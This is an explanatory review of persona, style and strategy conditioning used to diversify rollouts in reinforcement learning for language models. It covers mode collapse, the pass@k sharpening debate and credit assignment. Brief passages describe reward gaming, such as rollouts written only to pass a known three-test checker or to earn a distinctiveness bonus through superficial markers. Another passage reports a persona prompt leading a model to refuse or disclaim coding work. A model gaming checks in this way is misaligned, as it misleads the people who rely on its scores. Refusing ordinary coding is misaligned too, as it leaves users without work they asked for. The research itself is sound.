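# Persona-conditioned rollouts as a source of diversity in reinforcement learning for language models

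## How reinforcement learning narrows what a model tries

Persona-conditioned rollouts are training attempts that a language model makes under an added instruction about who it is, such as a mathematician or a carpenter. Developers use them to vary what a model tries during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Variety matters because a model can learn only from what it tries, and reinforcement learning tends to make its attempts more alike. Few researchers have tested whether personas themselves make attempts more varied. Most of the evidence comes from instructions that suggest a strategy or from varied prompt templates.

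### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The policy is the model's probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is its numerical score.

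Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves the scoring to a program. The program compares a final answer in mathematics with the known one, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method with a widely used variant named DAPO, then compares each rollout with the others sampled for the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

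A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

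If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. On hard tasks, most groups are like this. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, less than 1% of its groups of eight will contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the tasks that most need new ways of reasoning give no signal.

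### How one correct answer crowds out the others

RLVR rewards only correctness. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers. The objective favors neither policy, so chance variation in sampling determines which one the model learns.

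Suppose a model solves a task correctly by algebra with probability 0.4 and by geometry with probability 0.1. A group of eight rollouts then contains, on average, 3.2 algebra solutions and 0.8 geometry solutions. Every correct rollout has the same advantage, so algebra receives four times as much reinforcement. Its probability rises faster, and it appears even more often in the next group. Lochab and colleagues show that at each update the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions, π₁ and π₂, changes on average by η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂), where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct rollout and K the group size. The change therefore always favours the likelier solution, and it grows with the gap between the two probabilities.

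Probabilities must sum to one, so some of algebra's gain comes from geometry. Once geometry's probability has fallen to 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight responses include it. In the other groups, geometry gets no reinforcement and its probability falls a little further. The end state is mode collapse, in which a model's responses concentrate on one or a few of the possible good ones.

The same authors tested the mechanism in a setting small enough to observe completely. They used GRPO to train a policy over 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps from each of five random seeds. When the probabilities of the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs, and the same happened with a ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. When the three started equally likely, one output still came to dominate each run, but which one depended on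 chance. One output dominated three runs, and the other two dominated one run each. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high in all cases, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the loss of diversity.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loop to the objective of maximising average reward. They take sampling noise out of the picture and let a policy follow the exact gradient. The log-ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. Even with equal rewards the likelier outcome pulls ahead, because its probability multiplies its own update. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable and that better exploration only delays it. For equally good answers their equation also contains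 a brake: as the policy nears full accuracy, the advantage of each correct answer shrinks towards zero and the drift slows. The pull is strongest while the model still fails often. (Both papers go on to give rarer correct answers more weight in training.)

In a language model, unlike in the list of 20 outputs, an update that favours one response also changes many related ones, but the narrowing is still visible. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses per problem on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model (before reinforcement learning) produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, while its GRPO-trained version produced 3.2. The number of distinct final answers, including wrong ones, fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so much of the lost variety was in wording.

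### Entropy, pass@k and coverage

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy at that position is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.06 when one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01. Developers often track average token entropy during training as a sign of remaining variety, but it can rise while the model's final answers become less varied. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the entropy of final answers over 32 responses. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

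A more direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 0.53. Averaged over many problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve within a large number of attempts.

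The results of Zhang and colleagues on the 120 AIME problems show how differently the two ends of the scale can behave:

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | After GRPO, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training nearly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, and by 256 attempts the advantage had gone.

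### The dispute over sharpening

Curves like these started a debate over whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only sharpens it, making answers it could already reach more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for sharpening. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems at small k, and the base models solved more at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Because many attempts allow lucky guesses, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are hard to pass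 by guessing.

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, allowing about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts in the main comparisons. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model had missed and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. The researchers note that a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so "missed" means that a correct solution was too rare to turn up within the allowed attempts. Sharpening can still greatly improve single-attempt accuracy. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised it from 12% to 96%, although the base model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

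Replies in 2026 weakened some of this evidence. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine public RLVR models with a test that requires statistical support for both a lead over the base model at few attempts and a deficit at many. At the usual limits on response length, only one model passed, narrowly, and none passed after correction for multiple tests. These limits distort the curves because base models write longer responses and reach the limit more often. With a higher limit of 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between 10 and 60 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported deficit. In controlled GRPO runs, the deficit appeared near 200 attempts and lasted to 4,096.

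Chen Yang also found that the loss is very uneven across problems. Most hard problems became easier after training, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model's answers collapsed onto a single wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The competition between correct answers described earlier does not explain a collapse onto a wrong answer, so it can be only part of the explanation for the loss.

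*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) examined gains in single-attempt accuracy across 20 released models. Most of the gain came from finishing within the length limit or answering correctly more reliably. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. This small figure is more significant because eight failures is a lenient test for counting a problem as new.

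Researchers on the opposing side work mostly with tasks that combine simpler skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which RLVR combines sub-tasks the base model can already solve into reasoning paths the base model lacks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers and then improved on puzzles with five, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a pass@32 of nearly 70%. The models also recovered whole families of expressions that the researchers had held out of training. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped a model chain more sub-problems together only when earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model had every individual skill.

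*Primitives and Paths* (2026) most convincingly reconciles the published studies by proposing that the outcome depends on whether the model has the component skills and whether it produces complete solutions often enough for reward to reinforce them. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that already had some successes, and training that created such successes made large later gains possible. On that reading, the studies disagree less than they seem to, because their models started in different states. The paper also gives the best reason to diversify the rollouts, since reward can reinforce a rare success only if it appears in the sample.

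It is less clear whether this loss of coverage is unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a model of training where prompts share a set of strategies, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on some prompt once the strategies have specialised. Zhang and colleagues generated text with the base model and used the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid kept most of the accuracy gain and solved 67.5% of problems at k = 256, against 61.4% for the trained model. Because the hybrid runs two models at once, the result does not refute the theorem, but it shows that useful choices learned in training can coexist with much of the base model's variety.

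### Raising the temperature, or changing the prompt

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. Doubling it from 1 to 2 turns odds of 99 to 1 into odds of about 10 to 1. The most likely token stays the same, and the extra randomness applies at every position, including the digits of a sum the model had right. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of training bonuses for entropy in *PAEC*, because many tokens in a long solution are formatting or connecting words and few determine which approach the solution takes.

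In two studies, raising the temperature after training did not bring lost solutions back. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and found the best coverage at the original 0.6. Because both teams changed the temperature only after training, their results don't show what a higher temperature during training would have preserved. An entropy bonus does act during training, but Lochab and colleagues found that the best setting raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In their 20-output experiment, the bonus kept variety by moving probability to wrong answers.

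Conditioning changes the prompt instead. A condition is text that a developer adds to the task prompt to change how the model responds, and the plain prompt is the task without it. Suppose the task is to count the three-digit numbers that contain at least one 7, and the model now nearly always sorts the cases by the position of the 7. A persona is a condition that tells the model who it is, such as "You are a bookkeeper." A rollout with this persona might count hundred by hundred, finding 19 numbers in each of eight hundreds and 100 in the 700s, for a total of 252. A strategy prompt, such as "Count what you do not want, then subtract," suggests an approach without assigning an identity. It leads to 900 − 8 × 9 × 9, which is also 252. A style condition, such as "Answer cheerfully," may well produce the usual count in more cheerful wording.

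A persona instruction is in place before the first token, so it can steer the whole attempt in one direction, whereas temperature affects each token separately. Even a small change at the start can matter a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues forced their base model to begin each response with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. But "Alright" is not a persona, and it copied a habit that training had already rewarded. A persona meant for exploration has to produce correct attempts that the plain prompt rarely produces. If every persona-conditioned rollout in a group fails, the advantages are still zero.

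## Choosing the personas, styles or strategies to condition on

How much a condition helps exploration depends on how much it raises the chance of a rare correct attempt and on how many other conditions share the rollouts.

### The mixture policy

Suppose a developer draws a condition I for each rollout with probability p(I) and adds it to the task prompt x. The rollouts then come from a mixture of policies:

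π_mix(y | x) = Σ p(I) · π(y | x, I)

The sum runs over every condition in the set, which can include the plain prompt. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) use this formula in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, with five strategy prompts as the conditions. Conditions can make rare responses likely enough to appear within the sampling budget. Dilkes and colleagues instead describe the benefit as wider support. The support of a policy is the set of responses with a probability above zero, and the support of a mixture is the union of the supports of its parts. This is correct, but language models give every possible response some probability. The plain prompt therefore already has the widest possible support unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling, which Dilkes and colleagues did not do.

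Suppose an approach has probability 0.002 under the plain prompt, so a developer needs 500 rollouts on average to see it once. The developer then uses five equally likely conditions, one of which raises the probability to 0.05 while the other four leave it at 0.002. The mixture produces the approach with probability (0.05 + 4 × 0.002) / 5 = 0.0116, or once in about 86 rollouts. The chance that a group of eight rollouts includes it rises from 1.6% to 8.9%.

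The gain shrinks as the set of conditions grows. With 50 conditions, only one of which helps, the expected number of rollouts is 338. A mixture can also increase the number of rollouts needed. If the probability is already 0.05 under the plain prompt, adding four conditions that lower it to 0.002 raises the expected number from 20 to 86. In all these cases, the relevant probability is that of using the approach successfully.

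### What each kind of condition is likely to change

For the task of counting the three-digit numbers that contain a 7, a developer could choose among seven kinds of condition:

| Kind | Example | What it is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a bookkeeper." | Vocabulary, level of detail and assumed knowledge; sometimes the method, or whether the model answers at all |
| Style | "Answer cheerfully." | Tone, wording and length |
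| Output format | "Number each step." | Layout and the amount of written working |
| Named technique | "Count the complement." | The method, if the technique fits the task |
| Behavioural instruction | "Try two-digit numbers first." | The order of work and the amount of checking |
| Belief about the task or its grading | "This has a two-line solution." | Effort, and the choice between methods |
| Self-written strategy | The model writes a plan before it starts | The method, within the range of plans the model tends to write |

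The last column is partly a prediction from what each text asks for, because direct comparisons are rare. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) provides one. It trains a model to give varied answers to open-ended requests, sampling six responses to each request under six numbered roles ("You are role 1" and so on). A response that passes a quality threshold earns extra reward for differing in meaning from the most similar other response in the group. The researchers then repeated the training with other conditions and measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the responses.

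Before training, the numbered roles raised diversity only from 0.132 to 0.145, and average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 56.6%. After training, diversity reached 0.257 with the six numbered roles and 0.239 when every response had the same role. Six written personas, among them "a rigorous mathematician" and "a skeptical analyst", reached 0.194, about the same as the 0.197 for instructions to begin the response with the name of a fruit. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward for diversity, and the content of the personas added little beyond what the fruit names did. But the prompts were simple requests such as naming a shade of blue, and distance in meaning between such answers may be a poor guide to diversity of method in mathematics.

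Dilkes and colleagues chose five instructions that each specify a method for solving the problem: work backwards from the result, build an example that attains a proven bound, look for symmetry, split the problem into independent parts, or restate it in another domain. They contrast these with response-format templates, which do not specify a method, but they did not train a model with such templates for comparison.

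Work on robots gives some support for changing the instruction instead of adding noise. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), adding noise to a robot's actions produced movements close to the original ones, while changing the prompt produced distinct behaviours. A second model examined the robot's failures and reworded the task in terms the robot's policy could act on. Training then improved the policy even on tasks where it had never succeeded. These prompts were written to correct particular failures, so a fixed list of personas might help much less.

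Few experiments, if any, seem to have varied a model's beliefs to encourage exploration, though the idea is plausible. For example, a model told that a short solution exists might abandon a long calculation sooner. Varying beliefs about grading is risky, however, because a model told that the checker runs only three tests may write some rollouts just to pass those tests, and the reward will reinforce them.

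### Strategies that the model writes for itself

A developer can also let the model propose the strategies. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* when training agents, which are models that take a series of actions in software or a simulated world. They rewarded the agents only for reaching the goal.

The method has three parts. First, a strategy prompt asks the model to write a short plan before each action. Second, the training system samples this plan at a higher temperature than the rest of the response, 1.2 against 0.7 in most of the experiments, so that plans vary while their execution stays careful. The third part is reflection. In about a quarter of rollouts, the prompt includes a plan that failed earlier on the same task, and the model has to criticise it and write a better one. In most of the experiments,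 prompts include a successful plan less often than a failed one.

One task shows why the researchers put the randomness into the plan. A phone agent had to save a note as a .txt file, which required opening a small menu to change the file extension. With ordinary sampling, the agent tried this step 16 times and tapped slightly different points on the same wrong part of the screen. With varied plans, it tapped different controls, and one of them opened the menu.

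The experiments covered four environments, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives single-attempt success on tasks that the models had not seen in training, averaged over three training runs:

| Environment | Task | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Hard programming problems, with retries | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| AndroidWorld | Operating phone apps from screenshots | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
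| Language Rearrangement | Moving objects in simulated homes | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | Calling tools in simulated apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The phone results rest on only 30 test tasks and the app results on only 57, but the effect has the same direction in every setting. On the training tasks, the method also beat a version of GRPO that adds token entropy to the advantage, and its final success rate was on average 27% higher, in relative terms, than the next best method's. In coding, it beat two other methods, one that rewards novel outputs and one that also writes an abstract plan first.

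The coding result is relevant to the dispute over sharpening. The starting model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-Guided Exploration ended with a single-attempt success rate of 73%, so it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had missed in all of those attempts. The best competing method reached 64%.

The gain came from the mixed temperatures and the reflection, not the strategy prompt. Szot and colleagues gave every competing method the same prompt, and in a separate comparison, adding the prompt barely changed GRPO's results. To separate the effects of temperature and reflection, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 144 coding problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 256 attempts. Mixing temperatures worked better than using one temperature, high or low, for the whole response. Reflection also helped,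 and failed plans mattered more than successful ones.

These results are harder to interpret because reflection adds information as well as variety. In coding, the model sees the failed plan along with the tests it failed or the error it caused, so some of the gain may come from correcting mistakes. The researchers found that their method produced more kinds of outcome than GRPO, counting two programs as different if they failed different sets of tests. This is good evidence that the variety goes beyond wording, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from that variety.

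The method also needs a capable model. The 600-million-parameter model's success rate stayed near zero with or without the method, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved with it. The researchers ran each size only once.

### What personas cost

There are more studies of persona prompts, but most measure the quality of single answers. They still matter for training because a persona that lowers accuracy leaves fewer correct rollouts to reinforce.

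In the broadest recent comparison, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote each request with and without the role. Both versions had the same checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences or a forbidden word. Across eight models, including the role lowered strict compliance with these requirements, as checked by a program, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Adjusting for answer length barely changed the effect.

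The benefits varied much more. Scores for expert depth, which includes priorities, trade-offs and edge cases, rose by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest gains call for caution because the main grader was also a Qwen model, though graders from three other model families also found an improvement in a sample of 200 pairs.

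In RLVR, the loss of compliance could lower reward considerably, because a checker usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place and a correct solution in the wrong format can score 0. The loss may be well below 17 points, though, because compliance fell most on requirements about the body of the text and less on those about its outer form.

On difficult factual questions, expert personas bring little. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested six models from OpenAI and Google, all older than the current ones, on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt. No expert persona reliably improved accuracy for any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often reduced it. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to answer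 in more than 40% of trials when its assigned expertise did not match the question. (The same model did better as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", by almost 10 points, which the researchers treat as a quirk.)

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results for expert personas across nine open models and 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Those written for the individual question produced small gains on average. Irrelevant details were more harmful. A name or a favourite colour could lower scores by almost 30 points, although that figure comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours on a single task. Biographical details in a persona can evidently change a model's behaviour substantially without making it more useful.

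The most extreme case is in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, where Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models several paragraphs of biography and twelve coding tasks. When the biography described a research librarian, the share of tests that Claude Opus 4.8 passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. It opened most responses with a disclaimer about not being a programmer, and 12 of 60 responses contained no code. With the same biography, GPT-5.5's share fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Two engineer personas changed the length of the programs without improving them, though scores were already so high that an improvement would have been hard to see.

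With one of those engineer personas, a minimalist who preferred small changes, Claude's five programs for the same task became more alike in structure. A persona can therefore make its rollouts differ from those of other personas while reducing the variety among its own.

Average accuracy is an imperfect measure of a persona's value for exploration. Basil and colleagues report that personas sometimes greatly raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions while barely changing the average. Suppose a persona solves two problems that the plain prompt never solves, but fails on ten that the plain prompt solves easily. It would be a bad replacement for the plain prompt, but it may be worth including in a mixture. The study ran 25 trials per question, so some of the large changes are probably due to chance, and a developer would need fresh samples to confirm them.

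### Rules for selecting a set

The most defensible rule is to choose each condition for the problems it solves that the others don't. Dilkes and colleagues had two larger Claude models solve 250 training problems and condensed the correct solutions into ten candidate strategies, each in three wordings. Qwen3-4B then tried another 250 problems under every wording, 16 times each. The researchers first selected the strategy that solved the most problems, then repeatedly added the one that solved the most of those remaining. Under this rule, a strategy that solves few problems can be chosen over one that solves many, if the set already covers the problems the stronger one solves.

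The evidence that careful selection helps is weak. The five chosen strategies together solved 235 of the 250 problems, while the worst possible five from the same ten solved 227. These totals allow 240 attempts per problem, enough for almost any set to solve most of them, so the test could hardly have shown a large difference. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), another study of strategy prompts, choosing prompts at random from a pool gave better single-attempt accuracy than taking the top-ranked ones or letting the model write its own. Having a varied pool probably matters more than ranking its prompts precisely.

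The evidence for removing harmful conditions is firmer. Developers should drop personas that imply ignorance, lead the model to refuse, or break the format the checker expects. They should also drop names, hobbies and other irrelevant details, unless a test shows that they help. Developers can check all of this with a few hundred samples before training.

Preferring strategy prompts to personas is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. A strategy prompt states the change the developer wants, whereas a persona leaves the model to infer it. The results with written personas in *Forty Shades of Blue* also give no reason to expect much from identity alone. A fair test would train the same model on the same problems, once with strategy prompts and once with personas, and compare how many correct methods it found.

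The set of conditions should also stay small and include the plain prompt. The conditions share the rollouts, so each useless condition leaves fewer for the useful ones. The plain prompt keeps the approaches that already work in the mixture, and Dilkes and colleagues always include it.

Finally, developers should test personas, styles and strategies on the model they intend to train. The librarian persona disrupted one model and barely affected another, and the five strategy prompts of Dilkes and colleagues raised coverage in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but lowered it in a 4-billion-parameter one. A single test before training may not be enough, because Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *PerMix-RLVR* that RLVR makes models less sensitive to persona prompts.

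## Assigning conditions to rollouts and dividing the credit

A developer with a set of conditions must decide which one, if any, to give each rollout. GRPO scores a rollout against the rest of its group, so this assignment also affects how much credit a success receives. In one design, all rollouts in a group share a condition, and the condition changes from group to group. The comparison is fair because all the rollouts answer the same prompt, but approaches from different conditions are never compared within a group. In the other design, conditions vary within the group. Different approaches are then compared directly, but a rollout can score above the group average merely because its condition made the problem easier. The main experiments with added prompts use output formats, strategy prompts or numbered labels as conditions, not personas.

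### How the comparison group changes the credit

Suppose eight rollouts attempt one problem, four under condition A with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and four under condition B with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. In a single group of eight, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure has −1. If A and B form separate groups, each success under A has an advantage of +0.58, while the single success under B has +1.73. The single failure under A has −1.73, and each failure under B has −0.58.

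Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, analyse this difference for agents that answer questions with a search engine. They sort rollouts into subgroups by the number of searches. Before division by the standard deviation, the whole-group advantage splits into two parts:

r − group mean = (r − subgroup mean) + (subgroup mean − group mean)

The second part is an offset that every rollout in the subgroup receives, whether its answer is right or wrong. In the example, the offset is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, and it accounts for a quarter of the variance in the advantages.

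The harm the offset does depends on what creates the subgroups. A search agent's own policy determines how often it searches, so the offset carries some information about which number of searches works best. When the developer adds the condition instead, the offset carries no such information, but in training on the conditioned prompt it mostly cancels out over many groups and leaves only noise. It cancels because it pushes up or down whatever the model wrote, and the model samples each response in proportion to its probability. If the developer also uses these rollouts to train the model on the plain prompt, the offset no longer cancels, because the responses have different probabilities under that prompt. An offset in A's favour then pushes the model's answers to the plain prompt towards responses typical of A, whatever their quality.

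Zhu and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. Comparing rollouts only within subgroups raised average accuracy from 33.3% to 36.7% for the base version and from 29.2% to 39.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Blending in some of the whole-group comparison raised these averages to 41.6% and 40.5%. The 29.2% baseline is weak because ordinary GRPO training of the instruction-tuned version collapsed.

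*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel, though it varied images instead of prompts. The model was asked the same question about up to three versions of a photograph, which differed in one small object and so had different answers. After training with a separate GRPO group for each version, the model answered every version correctly in 59.3% of the test sets, compared with 52.6% after training with all versions pooled in one group. Pooling rewards lucky guesses, because a model that always answers "smartphone" is right for one version in three, and each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.41. In separate groups, all of its guesses about a given version score the same, so their advantage is 0. Pooling may do less damage with personas, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't change with the persona.

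Splitting rollouts into separate groups makes each group smaller. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a success depends only on the counts in its group and equals √(failures / successes). One success among four rollouts therefore gets +1.73 whether the reasoning was sound or lucky. Smaller groups are also more likely to produce no signal. At a success rate of 10%, a group of eight contains a success 57% of the time, compared with 34% for a group of four. A group of one never produces a signal, because its reward always equals the group mean.

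### One condition per group: PrAg-PO

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew a prompt template at random for each problem and used it for all eight rollouts. The templates mostly set conditions on format. Some require the reasoning and the answer to be inside special tags, and some specify no format. Others ask for a separate checking step or begin the response with "Let's think step by step".

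The researchers used 13 templates for two of their models and 35 for the third, which benefited from more variety. For that model they left out the templates that prompt checking, because it already rechecked its work so often that these templates slightly lowered accuracy. Each update combines 32 groups, so the model still learns from many templates at once.

Each template has its own format reward, which the training procedure adds to the reward for a correct answer. If a template requires four tags, each tag that appears exactly once earns a quarter of a point, regardless of the order of the tags. Templates without format requirements give every rollout one point, and this constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Sharing a template within a group matters because otherwise a rollout could gain an advantage just from having an easier format. Simple format rules worked best.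 One stricter rule, which gave no format reward when more than 70 characters followed the final answer, led training to collapse early.

Lu and colleagues explain the benefit by the averaging of gradients, the directions in which training changes the model. They write the average gradient under template k as

G_k = G_shared + ξ_k

where G_shared improves reasoning under any template and ξ_k reflects the wording and format of template k. Training with a single template follows the same ξ at every step, and the model can overfit to it. Averaging over many templates keeps G_shared and shrinks the rest. If the 13 template-specific parts were independent and equally large, their average would be about 3.6 times smaller than any one of them. In practice they overlap, since nearly all the templates ask for the final answer in a box and many ask for step-by-step work. This is an argument about stability,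 and it would hold even if the templates produced no new approaches at all.

The training data were 8,523 competition problems. The table gives accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first averaged over benchmarks and then over individual questions:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6% / 48.4% | 44.1% / 49.6% | 45.2% / 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8% / 56.5% | 54.4% / 57.6% | 58.2% / 62.3% |
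| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7% / 54.1% | 53.9% / 60.7% | 56.2% / 62.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The researchers tested saved versions of each model (checkpoints) at regular intervals on the benchmarks themselves and reported the best results. The two PrAg-PO figures in each row come from different checkpoints. For Qwen3-1.7B, the checkpoint with the best benchmark average had a question average of 60.7%, no better than DAPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checkpoint with the best question average only matched DAPO on the benchmark average. Reporting the best results also favours longer runs, which have more checkpoints, and PrAg-PO ran longer before collapsing. The lead on the DeepSeek model is large enough to remain convincing despite this selection, as it holds for both averages at both checkpoints.

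The clearer result is that PrAg-PO trains stably for longer. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was still improving after 2,000 steps, while the GRPO and DAPO runs in the study collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500. There is little evidence that it widens exploration. The tests scored one answer per question, so they did not measure coverage, and token entropy was steadier than under DAPO but not consistently higher. When the researchers gave one trained model the same problem under three templates, the solutions differed in layout and emphasis but were mathematically similar.

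### When the model ignores its condition

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same templates but without the format rewards. Accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. They read the rollouts and found that the model largely ignored the templates and wrote in free form.

When the reward depends only on correctness, the model's usual form can displace the requested ones, much as one correct answer displaces others. Each success in the usual form makes that form more likely under every template, until the template has little effect. Oh and colleagues' finding that RLVR reduces sensitivity to persona prompts suggests that the same could happen to personas. But the ablation result has another possible explanation. Differences in format reward produce nonzero advantages even in a group where every answer is wrong, so removing the format rewards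 also removed some of the learning signal.

A program can count tags, but it can't easily check whether a rollout solved a problem as a bookkeeper would. An older idea avoids the need for a separate rule for each condition. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for behaviour that reveals which condition it had. Their method, DIAYN, gives the agent a random label z, called a skill, and trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the states s that the agent visits. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) gives the reward as

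reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label, and p is the label's probability before anyone has seen the behaviour. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance (q = 0.25) and 1.28 when it assigns 90% probability to the right skill. The skills become more distinct over training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DIAYN as a method for when task rewards are rare or the tasks are not yet known.

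*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Eysenbach also co-authored, is a version for language models. It puts a numbered label such as "Strategy 3" before the problem and gives every rollout in a group the same label. A rollout earns a bonus for each token that is more likely under its own label than on average over all labels. The method calculates this bonus from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no discriminator. On GSM8K, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gained about 3% in pass@k with no loss in single-attempt accuracy, but a third, with 1.5 billion parameters, got worse.

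The bonus rewards any difference between responses written under different labels, not only differences in method. A model could earn some of it just by opening each response with its strategy number. Rewarding distinguishable personas carries the same risk, since accents and catchphrases are easier to tell apart than ways of solving a problem.

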